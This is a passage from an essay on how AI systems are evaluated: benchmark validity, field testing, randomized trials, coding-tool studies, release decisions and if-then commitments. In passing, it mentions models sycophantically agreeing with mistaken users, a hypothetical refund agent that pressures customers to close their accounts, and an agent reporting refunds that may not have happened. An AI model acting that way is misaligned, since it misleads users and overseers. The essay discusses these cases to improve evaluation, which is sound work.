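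The first figure is better than Wallach and colleagues' criticism suggests, but a paper can define a concept without connecting the definition to anything observable. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both define stereotyping, but the crowdworkers still had to guess how to apply the definitions.

The review involved judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so its percentages should not be applied to developers' own safety tests.

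Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from their findings, starting with defining the concept precisely and stating what the definition excludes. They also advise designers to measure the concept's components separately and control for unrelated skills that affect the score. For example, a benchmark that requires a strict answer format may partly test whether the model can follow formatting instructions. The other recommendations cover choosing representative tasks, reusing old datasets, preparing for test questions to leak into training data, comparing models statistically, analysing errors and justifying the benchmark's validity.

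Comparing benchmarks that share a label provides a different kind of evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other.

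For several safety concepts, benchmarks meant to measure the same concept did not rank models similarly. Correlations between benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, rankings on reasoning and knowledge tests matched each other about as well as rankings on two reasoning tests did, so the separate labels added little information. A shared score format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

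BBQ, a well-known bias test, shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what it is meant to. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

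Desai and Wallach each worked on both papers, so the findings are not an independent test of the framework. Desai and colleagues also decided which benchmarks belonged under the same label, often from vague descriptions. They did not control for general ability, which may raise scores on many capability tests. They say that weak correlations among safety benchmarks may reflect a concept with several dimensions rather than poor construction. Measures of *giving way* and *endorsing an error* would also correlate weakly, though neither is a bad measure of what it defines.

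Readers may have trouble finding out which meaning a benchmark uses. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked the public documentation of 635 benchmarks against a reporting scheme and found that the median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the expected information. The scheme covers much more than definitions, and some designers may have defined their concepts without publishing the definitions.

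### Starting from the claim

Most evaluators will use tests that somebody else designed for another purpose. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work with them. Salaudeen and colleagues begin with a claim that somebody wants to make and work out what evidence would support it, whereas Wallach and colleagues begin with a concept and look for a valid way to measure it. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

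Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a model does well on it, the narrowest claim is that the model can answer questions of this kind. The evaluator then has to show that the questions cover the three subjects properly and, if the claim extends to other settings, that the result holds there too (external validity).

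A broader claim is that the model is good at answering scientific questions in general. An evaluator could still observe this ability directly, but GPQA is now a proxy for it. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on an accepted outside standard, such as real graduate examinations. Psychologists call this criterion validity.

The broadest claim is that the model can reason. Reasoning is an abstract concept, or construct, so the evaluator also needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. This includes evidence on whether GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and whether memorised facts could explain the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues find the evidence in the original GPQA paper insufficient to settle either question. Extending the claim to medical diagnosis would also require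 an account of how scientific and medical reasoning are related. Psychologists have mapped such relationships for human intelligence in what they call nomological networks, but AI researchers mostly lack these maps.

Narrowing the claim makes an imperfect test useful. A sycophancy test that asks "Are you sure?" cannot support the claim that a model is honest with its users, but it may support the claim that the model keeps to correct answers when a user questions them. The risk is that the broad claim appears in the press release even though the technical report contains only the narrow one. A safety decision may also depend on the broad claim, in which case narrowing it shows only that the necessary evidence is missing.

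### Objections

Critics can say that an explicit definition exposes a dispute without ending it. The invented table shows why X and Y change places, but not which ranking should decide a purchase or a release. Wallach and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their position is "not a panacea" and that understanding a problem better does not automatically lead to better policy.

An evaluator can label the same transcripts under both definitions and report both rates. A company buying a model to answer tax questions could then reasonably give more weight to the rate of errors endorsed. If a regulator needs a single number for a rule, someone will still have to choose a definition, but the choice will be visible.

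The method also takes time, which is scarce in AI evaluation. Wallach and colleagues reply that evaluators who already think about their assumptions will find it easy to write them down. They consider consulting social scientists optional, though wise for high-stakes uses. They agree that adopting the method would be a lot of work but don't estimate how much, which weakens their reply. A one-page definition takes little time to write, but checking it against other instruments can require a lot of computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced chips. However, a definition can be reused. An evaluator who has defined *endorsing an error* for one chatbot can start from the same text for its successor and spend the time saved on new conversations.

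The most serious objection is that whoever writes the definition has the power to decide which harms appear in the results. A company that defines sycophancy as *giving way*, for example, need never report how often its model agrees with a mistaken user from the start. *Position* comes mostly from researchers at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products, so the objection applies to its own proposal.

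Wallach and colleagues reply that separating the definition from the instrument lets more people take part. They name open-source developers, policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities, who may struggle to challenge a classifier or a scoring script but can argue with a written definition. In their example, people with disabilities might point out that the list of demeaning patterns omits calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues add that people left out of drafting the definition may feel excluded even if the evaluator consults them later, which is a good reason to invite them at the start.

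This is a convincing argument for publishing definitions, but it gives outsiders no authority. The framework has no rule for who must be invited or what happens if the developer rejects their suggestions. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing the rejected definitions alongside the chosen one, and by letting an outside group apply any of them to the same transcripts to check whether the result changes. The developer would first have to release those transcripts or give the group access to them.

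## Judging systems by their effects in use rather than by stated goals

An evaluator who tests a chatbot against a published definition of sycophancy can miss its other effects, however good the definition is. If the chatbot's main effect in a school is that pupils stop attempting hard problems, counting how often it agrees with mistaken users will not reveal this. Some evaluators therefore first look at what happens when people use a system, then ask whether it is good for them.

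### Goal-free and responsive evaluation

In "Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation" (1972), the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that an outside evaluator should avoid learning what a programme is for. An evaluator who knows the goals looks for the intended effects and treats all others as side effects, even though these may matter more to the people affected. A goal-free evaluator looks for all the effects and compares them with those people's needs. A need is something people are badly off without, which may differ from what they ask for and from what the programme's managers hoped to provide.

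In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI system to write up consultations, hoping to save doctors' time. The evaluator is told which wards use the system but not what the hospital hoped to achieve. She watches the staff, reads the notes and talks to patients. She finds that doctors finish earlier, but the notes are twice as long as before, and night staff take longer to find a drug allergy in them. An evaluator who had set out to measure doctors' time would probably have reported a success.

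Disputed goals cause few problems for goal-free evaluation because the evaluator doesn't use them. Critics objected that she substitutes her own goals. Scriven answered that an evaluator can investigate needs as matters of fact. This is partly right, since night staff plainly need to find patients' allergies, but facts alone can't determine how much delay at night is acceptable to save a doctor an hour in the evening. An evaluator who never learns the goals also can't say whether a company kept its promises. Scriven pointed out that she can learn the goals later but can't forget them once she knows them, which suggests doing the goal-free part first.

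Robert Stake, an educational researcher, proposed a less strict approach in "Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation" (1975). A responsive evaluator pays more attention to a programme's activities than to its intentions, answers its audiences' questions, and reports their different values when judging success. The evaluator may hear the official goals, but organises the study around issues that staff, clients and others raise. The evaluator talks to these people, watches the programme, identifies their concerns, chooses observers and instruments to suit those concerns, and checks the findings with them. Stake allowed these steps in almost any order. He accepted some loss of precision in return for findings that people around the programme could use.

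A responsive evaluator at the hospital would learn about the night staff's problem by asking them. Wholey's followers would then want doctors, nurses and managers to agree on what the system should achieve, while Stake would let them disagree and report the disagreement.

### Watching people use AI

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of the same argument. It distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using AI. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. Whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work is a second-order question, which the paper assigns to programme evaluation.

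Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing and red teaming to observe AI systems in use. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions, under partly controlled conditions, and describe what they did with its answers. Evaluators randomise who gets which version where they can, and annotate the conversations to see which effects occurred. In red teaming, members of the public and experts attack the system to find weaknesses. Using both methods lets evaluators check whether those weaknesses also appear in ordinary use. Decision-makers would get evidence about how often a problem arises and what people do next. However, the proposal depends on facilities that did not exist when it was written, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that even thousands of testers' reports do not automatically add up to findings about the economy or democracy.

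The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already tried a similar combination in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024 and led by Schwartz. ARIA put the same applications through model testing, red teaming and field testing. In one pilot scenario, a chatbot had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting confidential information. Testers talked to the chatbot and answered questionnaires, and assessors annotated the conversations. NIST combined the answers and annotations into measures of how robust an application was in its context, so a decision-maker could compare the testers' experience with the assessors' view.

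*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a successor outside government, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). FRAME is based at Virginia State University and plans to run large online panels for many organisations at once. Panellists would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report where they became confused, gave up or switched tools. FRAME would also log whether they ignored the AI, overrode its recommendations or went back to their old way of working. Software would run the same tasks with scripted prompts. If the scripted runs and the panels produced very different results, a buyer would have reason to think that a system that does well in tests may not do well with users.

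FRAME's customers would receive six groups of indicators:

- how many people use a system, and how often
- how it fits into their tasks, including the work of checking and correcting it
- how well it works for different groups, such as speakers of different dialects
- early signs of harm in routine use
- its value to the organisation
- its longer-term effects on culture and society.

A transport company might use the indicators to decide which steps in routing freight could run without a dispatcher. FRAME is still a plan, and Schwartz and Waters report no trial results and deliberately leave the formulas for the indicators open. To protect confidential data, FRAME would recreate workplaces instead of using employers' own records. A hospital task, for example, would involve credentialed nurses. The panels might therefore discover that long notes slow nurses down, but not whether any patient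 received the wrong drug.

The CIRCLE framework, from the same group, covers a system's use after deployment as well as its testing. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) illustrates the framework's six stages with a classroom chatbot.

| Stage | In the classroom example | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | School leaders, teachers and communities say they fear over-reliance on the chatbot | Context brief |
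| Identify | Evaluators decide which changes in behaviour would count as over-reliance, and how to observe them | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers with different seniority and experience of AI take part in trials | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Evaluators examine how often teachers check AI-written quizzes, and compare this with automated tests | Findings report |
| Learn | Participants discuss what the results mean for them | Insights brief in plain language |
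| Extend | Schools track use and learning as conditions change | Monitoring plan |

The framework includes people who don't use the AI, since a pupil may be affected by a teacher's chatbot without opening it. Evaluators can recruit extra non-users and give their answers more weight. The work requires time, specialist staff and ethical review, and Schwartz and colleagues accept that many organisations could not manage it alone. The classroom example is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence that the six stages lead to better decisions.

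None of these projects is goal-free. *Reality Check* asks the parties to define their goals in a theory of change, and CIRCLE turns their worries into a defined concept before testing starts. The projects are closer to Stake's approach and share its weakness, which is that a teacher, for example, can only raise a worry that has occurred to her. CIRCLE partly allows for this by adding exploratory signals during monitoring to catch changes that nobody named at the beginning.

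### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

If pupils' marks fall after a school introduces a chatbot, the cause might be the chatbot, a new curriculum or an unusually weak year group. Impact evaluation estimates what would have happened without the tool. The British government has published guidance on doing this for AI interventions as a supplement to its evaluation manual, the Magenta Book. The usual methods are a randomized trial or a comparison with similar people who don't have the tool. Where neither is possible, evaluators usually test each step by which the tool is supposed to work.

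*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for uplift studies that randomly assign access to AI. Researchers have used this design to test, for example, whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The paper groups the guidelines under five principles, each with a question readers can ask about a trial.

- **Construct validity:** did the trial measure the ability it claims to measure, or something easier to score?
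- **Internal validity:** did access to the AI cause the difference?
- **External validity:** which people, tasks and settings does the result apply to?
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** are the numbers strong enough to support the claim?
- **Transparency, repeatability and verification:** can outsiders see what the researchers did, and check it?

AI creates particular problems for the second principle. People in the comparison group may use a chatbot on their own phones, which makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Colleagues may share its answers, and the developer may update the model during the study. Researchers should therefore monitor use, keep the model version constant, and randomise whole teams where individuals would influence each other. For new claims about AI's impact, the guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005. If the AI had no effect, a result at least as extreme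 would occur less than once in 200 trials, compared with the usual limit of once in 20.

The guidelines also include a template for reporting a result, with blanks for the population, kind of access, effect size, comparison and period. A company that announces "AI makes lawyers faster" would have to say which lawyers, on which task, and compared with what. The authors have not yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better research. The guidelines also don't cover observational studies, which are often all an evaluator can get once everybody in a company has the tool.

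### Two studies of software development

Software development is a good place to study the effects of AI in use because developers leave detailed records. Two observational studies from 2026 used these records to examine the effects of AI coding tools beyond writing code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests engineers merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

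Some of that increase would have happened anyway. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

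People may game a public target, for example by splitting one change into several. Judging from the records, this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, as the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The larger change was in review. The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the official target would have seen a success and missed these changes. It is unclear whether they did any harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of code changes afterwards, but the study has no data on outages, on how easy the code is to maintain, or on what customers gained, so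 it cannot show whether the company's products improved. The company gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) came closer to measuring final outcomes. It used public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased lines of code, the crudest measure, to more than 17 times their previous level. Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and releases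 by only 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on its input, and *σ* measures how easily that input can replace human effort. The estimate of *σ* is 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is one half, doubling the supply of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 per cent. More code makes little difference until people can review and release software faster, or AI takes over those jobs too.

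More releases don't necessarily benefit people, so the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Its main estimates cover only public projects, and people who adopt AI may differ from the people they were matched with in ways that past activity doesn't reveal.

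Both studies support tracing a system's effects beyond the measure its developer prefers, but they also show how hard it is to know where to stop. An evaluator who counted releases instead of commits would have a better measure but still would not know whether anybody needed the software. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that it has raised developers' quarterly code contributions, which are also only an intermediate measure, by just 3.6 per cent.

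### Harms that evaluators cannot wait for

Observing effects in use is reasonable when harms are fairly common, visible and reversible. A school that finds its pupils relying too much on a chatbot can restrict it next term. But nobody should learn from use whether a model can help someone start an epidemic. Decisions about such harms have to be made before they occur, and people who favor judging systems by their effects have to say what they would do before those effects are known.

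A developer can release a system in stages, giving it to a small group first and admitting more people after watching what happens. This limits the damage from common faults but provides little information about rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people use a model and none of them causes a serious incident. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. This calculation also assumes that the first users resemble the later ones, but developers usually pick trustworthy people for early access, and an attacker can wait for the general release. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it also cannot withdraw the model.

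Monitoring after release catches some problems that a small trial misses. In CIRCLE's final stage, automated systems collect data on use and outcomes, and people decide whether a change is needed. In the school example, they would follow trends for the district, the school, the classroom and the individual. Schwartz and colleagues want to avoid continuous surveillance of individuals and to collect no more data than necessary. Those limits are sensible for a school, but they make the method less suitable for finding one dangerous user among millions, whose behaviour would hardly change an average. Stricter monitoring might find that person, but it would reduce everyone else's privacy and miss anyone running a copy of the model on their own computer.

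Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to monitor, and a near miss may be an early sign of something worse. But the reports arrive late, and Schwartz and Waters warn that logs and feedback buttons are prone to survivorship bias because they miss people who gave up on a system without complaining. Estimating risk from a count of incidents also requires estimates of how many people used the system and how many incidents went unreported. For a model released last month, the absence of recorded catastrophes is only weak evidence of safety.

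Red teaming and harmless stand-in tasks can provide some evidence about use before release. FRAME would study emotional dependence through stand-ins, because deliberately making people dependent on a chatbot would be unethical. Nobody can check a stand-in for a catastrophe against the real thing.

Scriven's standard can still apply to a predicted effect, because an evaluator can know that people need protection from epidemics without reading a company's goals. But testers with a few weeks before a release can't look for every effect. They have to choose which routes to disaster to examine, and somebody has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to delay the release.

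## Designing each evaluation around a decision

Testers who can't look for every effect can choose which ones to look for by asking who will use the result, and for what. The evaluator Michael Quinn Patton built a method, utilization-focused evaluation, on that question. It begins with finding an intended user, the named person or body whose decision the evaluation should inform. Marvin Alkin, an evaluation theorist, had raised a similar point against Scriven in 1972. According to *Evaluation Focus Options* (Patton, 2008), Alkin thought goal-free evaluators were really working for a wider audience, such as national policymakers, and questioned whether that audience should come first.

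In the 1970s Patton and a group of students followed up 20 evaluations of US federal health programmes. In *Intended Uses of Findings*, Patton (2008) reports that nobody they interviewed had carefully considered how to use the findings before receiving them. Still, 78 per cent of the decision makers who responded and 90 per cent of the evaluators reported an impact on the programme. But none of the evaluations led directly and immediately to a major decision. In the most dramatic case, a negative evaluation carried about a third of the weight in a decision to end a pilot programme.

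Evaluations had an impact where somebody cared about the findings and took responsibility for getting them to the right people. Patton (2000), in *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, calls this the personal factor. He cites a 1991 study of 332 Canadian evaluations, in which evaluators who had identified specific decision makers reported more direct use of their findings. They were describing their own work, though, and officials who already wanted to change something may have been easier to identify.

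### From the user to the data

Patton's *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* (2002) divides the work into 12 parts. The evaluator first checks that the organisation will spend time and money on a useful evaluation, and that his or her own skills suit the job. The evaluator then recruits users of the evaluation who are interested, credible and available throughout, and who have links to an important group with a stake in the result.

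Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to issue refunds. The evaluation's intended user might be the head of customer service, who has to decide by March whether the agent may refund up to £50 without a person's approval. The bank's customers would only be an audience for the evaluation, because the evaluator couldn't meet with them all to plan it.

The user and the evaluator then agree on how the findings will be used. Patton's options include improving a programme, making a major decision about it and producing knowledge that others could apply. The head of customer service may want both a yes-or-no answer and a list of faults to fix, but a March deadline could force her to choose. She and the evaluator settle the questions and draft a design that uses methods whose results she would believe.

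Before collecting data, the evaluator invents some realistic findings and asks the user what she would do with them. If she is told that the agent handled 97 per cent of refunds correctly, she might reply that she can't decide without knowing whether the other 3 per cent went to thieves. If the draft design checked only that each refund went through, the evaluator can add a check on who owns the account. If the user would approve the agent at either 97 or 80 per cent, the bank doesn't need to pay for a precise estimate.

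Users need a draft design for the rehearsal, so they choose methods provisionally beforehand and can revise them afterwards. BetterEvaluation reproduces the later 17-step version of the checklist, which keeps this order. Once the data arrive, the evaluator interprets them with the user, helps her act on them and later checks whether she used them as intended.

The method is most vulnerable when users leave. A new head of customer service may have different questions, so the evaluator may have to renegotiate the design. Patton recommends working with several users so that one departure disrupts the evaluation less.

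He also objects to classifying his method as "decision-making" evaluation, because a user may want to understand a programme better without having a decision to make. Most AI proposals that resemble his are narrower and tie a test to a particular decision.

### When a test is worth running

At the end of the rehearsal, Patton has users judge for themselves whether the evaluation is worth doing, given its likely cost and expected uses. When the evaluation will inform a single decision, decision theory offers a calculation called the value of information, which measures how much the expected loss from that decision falls if the decision maker sees a test result first.

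Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Safeguards would cost £5 million and remove the danger, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cost £100 million. A test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe ones.

Without the test, releasing the model without safeguards carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. Always using safeguards is the better choice because it limits the loss to 5.

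The test lets the developer skip safeguards unless the model is flagged. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test flags it is 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8). The chance that the model is safe and the test flags it is 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.2). The developer therefore adds safeguards 26 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 1.3. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 2 per cent, which adds an average of 2. The total is 3.3, so the test saves 1.7 and is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay to the release.

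The test helps because its result can change what the developer should do. A flag raises the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 10 to about 31 per cent, and a clear result lowers it to 2.7 per cent. After a clear result, releasing the system without safeguards has an expected cost of 2.7, which is less than the cost of safeguards. If a dangerous release would cost 1,000 instead of 100, the expected cost after a clear result is 27. The developer should use safeguards whatever the test shows, so the test has no decision value.

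| Cost of an unguarded dangerous release | Never use safeguards | Always use safeguards | Follow the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 21.3 | 0 |

With these error rates, the test can affect the decision only if the loss from a dangerous release would be between about 16 and 185. A more accurate test would be useful for larger losses. If the loss were 1,000 and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the test would have to catch more than 96 per cent of dangerous models before a passing result could justify leaving out the safeguards.

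Developers seldom know such error rates, because they have no large collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe on which to check a test. The calculation still helps them find out which assumptions matter. But it covers only the decision whether to use safeguards, and a test that can't change that decision may still show which safeguards would work.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

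An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if an evaluation gives a stated result. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues that people who disagree about whether major risks from AI are imminent can still adopt one, as long as they agree that certain situations would require certain safeguards. Three months later Karnofsky gave the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying deployment if needed. The aim is to prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

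With the numbers above, when a dangerous release costs 100, following the test is the best policy for anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 1.3 and 17 per cent. Somebody who thinks it is 2 per cent and somebody who thinks it is 15 per cent can therefore accept the same rule, provided they roughly agree on the costs and the test's accuracy. Anyone who believes the cost would be 1,000 should ask for safeguards whatever the test result.

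METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government also helped develop the idea, according to the AI publication Transformer. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

An if-then commitment is similar to Patton's rehearsal, except that the answers are public. The main difference is that a company usually makes the promise, whereas Patton insists that "people, not organizations, use evaluation information". A developer following his advice would also name the person who must order the safeguards and check that this person has the authority to delay a release.

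Reuel and colleagues would ask evaluators to report such plans. For the Evaluation Cards project, they reviewed 52 works on AI evaluation, extracted 730 recommendations and used them to draw up a list of possible reporting items. Under "decision linkage", evaluators would explain which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger actions such as blocking a release, redesigning the system or increasing monitoring. They would also name the intended audience and any uses to avoid. Under another item, they would set thresholds and decision rules before running the test.

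Reuel and colleagues are still seeking agreement on the items as a standard through a Delphi process, which collects expert opinions over several rounds to find where people agree. The 52 works they reviewed give limited attention to the people who have to use results. The intended audience included developers in 38 works, policymakers in 12 and users of AI systems in only one. About 44 per cent of the recommendations concerned reporting and transparency, while 24 per cent concerned the purpose and scope of an evaluation, including the decisions it should inform.

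### Matching the evidence to the decision

Different decisions need different evidence. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that one verified case of a model giving usable help with building a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access to it. A team choosing between two versions of a product needs to test both under matched conditions. A team deciding whether to deploy one of them may need evidence about real outcomes, likely users and the organisation's ability to respond if something goes wrong.

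In the bank's case, a transcript in which the agent reports a refund doesn't prove that any money moved. The evaluator has to check the ledger and find out whether the customer was entitled to the money. Both checks take extra work, which is easier to justify when the decision depends on them.

Palia and colleagues at Microsoft propose a record that links one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. Before designing the test, a team writes down the proposed action and the claim needed to justify it. An independent reviewer, or one from another part of the organisation, then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The record names any decision maker who goes ahead despite remaining uncertainty. Palia and colleagues warn that the process could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for filling in the form. They base the proposal on practical experience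 and twelve illustrative types of product, and report no trial of it.

*MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a similar record for language models in high-stakes fields. The team writes one after each round of testing, listing the configuration, the scores and the decision that followed, even if the round ends without a release. The records would also reduce the damage when an intended user leaves, since the successor could see what the team had rejected and why.

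Foreign policy is a harder case because the parties dispute what success means and governments keep much of the evidence secret. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for statecraft, either directly or through a close substitute. Seven of the 12 used substitutes such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Governments may have secret evaluations, so the count covers only public research.

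Pozniak and Sania think much of the wider literature starts from the supply side, where researchers take a model and a possible failure, then look for tasks that expose it. They recommend starting from the demand side, with the work officials need to do. For each limited job, an evaluator would write a "task card" that defines the task, the human role and the scoring method. For a system that reviews draft agreements, the output might be a list of ambiguous clauses and new obligations. The evaluator could check directly whether the system cited the text accurately and ask experts to judge how it handled ambiguity, without scoring whether the agreement was wise.

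Responsibility returns to an accountable official at each point in the process. Where possible, the evaluator compares people working alone, the model working alone and the two together, which helps a ministry see whether the model improves on its existing procedure. Breaking the work into small tasks makes it easier to test, but a system could do well on every task card and still contribute to a poor negotiation. Pozniak and Sania accept that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would not be useful, and they have not yet tried the cards in a ministry.

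### Who chooses the questions

An intended user can narrow an evaluation to suit her own interests. If the bank has promised its head of customer service a bonus for cutting staff costs, she may prefer not to ask about customers whose valid refund requests the agent refused. Patton expects the evaluator to argue with her. His checklist calls for users who represent a range of legitimate interests, and for an explanation whenever the design leaves out a high-priority question. He also varies the evaluator's role with the situation. In a national evaluation of Food Stamps, the US programme that helped poor families buy food, the users would be congressional oversight committees, and he says the work's credibility would depend heavily on the evaluator's independence.

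These protections are weaker when a developer pays for the evaluation and controls access to the model. Patton wants evaluators to accept being judged by whether intended users use their work, which gives them a reason to avoid unwelcome questions. An outside reviewer can help, but may arrive after the user has chosen what to test. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to make a regulator one of the intended users from the start. Patton's method allows this because it doesn't require the user to be the organisation that runs the programme.

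People who don't make the decision may also bear most of the losses from it. Suppose that the developer would lose 10 and the public 90 in a dangerous release. Even after the test flags the model, the developer's own expected loss from releasing it without safeguards is only about 3, which is less than the 5 it would pay for them. If the developer considers only its own losses, it will release the model without safeguards whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing to it, even though it is worth 1.7 to the developer and the public combined.

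Pozniak and Sania describe the same problem in foreign policy, where a state's mistake can harm people abroad who have no way to hold it accountable. They want evaluators to specify whose objectives an evaluation represents and which harms it considers. Patton similarly concedes that no evaluation can serve everyone's interests equally well, but claims that his method at least makes clear whose interests it serves. Disclosing this, like publishing a definition, gives the people left out no authority. To change the developer's choice, somebody would have to make the developer pay for more of the harm or give the decision to a body that counts the public's losses.

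Testers sometimes discover something important that nobody had planned to use. For example, an evaluator looking for refund errors may notice that the agent is pressuring customers to close their accounts, when no decision about that was planned. Patton argues that people can use a finding without acting on it immediately. He cites Carol Weiss, an early researcher on how officials use evaluations, who described a process of "enlightenment" in which findings gradually change what decision makers consider important. In the Canadian study, evaluators reported this broader influence on thinking for 65 per cent of evaluations and direct use for 55 per cent.

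Patton also developed a version, which he calls developmental evaluation, for programmes whose goals keep changing. He had a five-year contract to evaluate a community leadership programme, and halfway through he told the staff to stop changing it so that he could measure its results. They refused, because they needed to keep adapting it to new groups. In developmental evaluation, the evaluator therefore joins the team and supplies evidence as its plans change. This suits a developer that is still improving a model, but it is less suitable for a regulator who needs an overall judgement of whether the model works, because it doesn't give one.

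A value-of-information calculation can't estimate the value of discovering a danger that nobody has imagined, because nobody can supply its probability or the harm it would cause. It would still be a mistake to treat that value as zero. An evaluator could reserve some testing time for open-ended exploration and agree beforehand who will receive reports of unexpected findings. That person should have the authority to order a follow-up test, or to restrict the system while the testers find out how serious the problem is.

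## Arguing a full case from incomplete evidence

Whoever receives the results of an evaluation still has to decide what they show as a whole. The bank's head of customer service may have a 97 per cent success rate, a worrying note about customers closing their accounts, and an engineer's assurance that the £50 limit works. None of these could justify approving the agent on its own. People who hold the fifth view expect this, and want evaluators to put all the evidence into an explicit argument so that others can find and challenge any weak step. Programme evaluators and safety engineers each have a method for building such an argument.

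### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, of Canada's Office of the Auditor General, proposed contribution analysis in 1999 for programmes that have no comparison group. When a government changes a rule for the whole country on one day, for example, nobody remains under the old rule, so an evaluator can't measure how much of a later improvement the change caused. Mayne had the more modest aim of showing that a reasonable person who saw the evidence would accept that the programme had made a difference.

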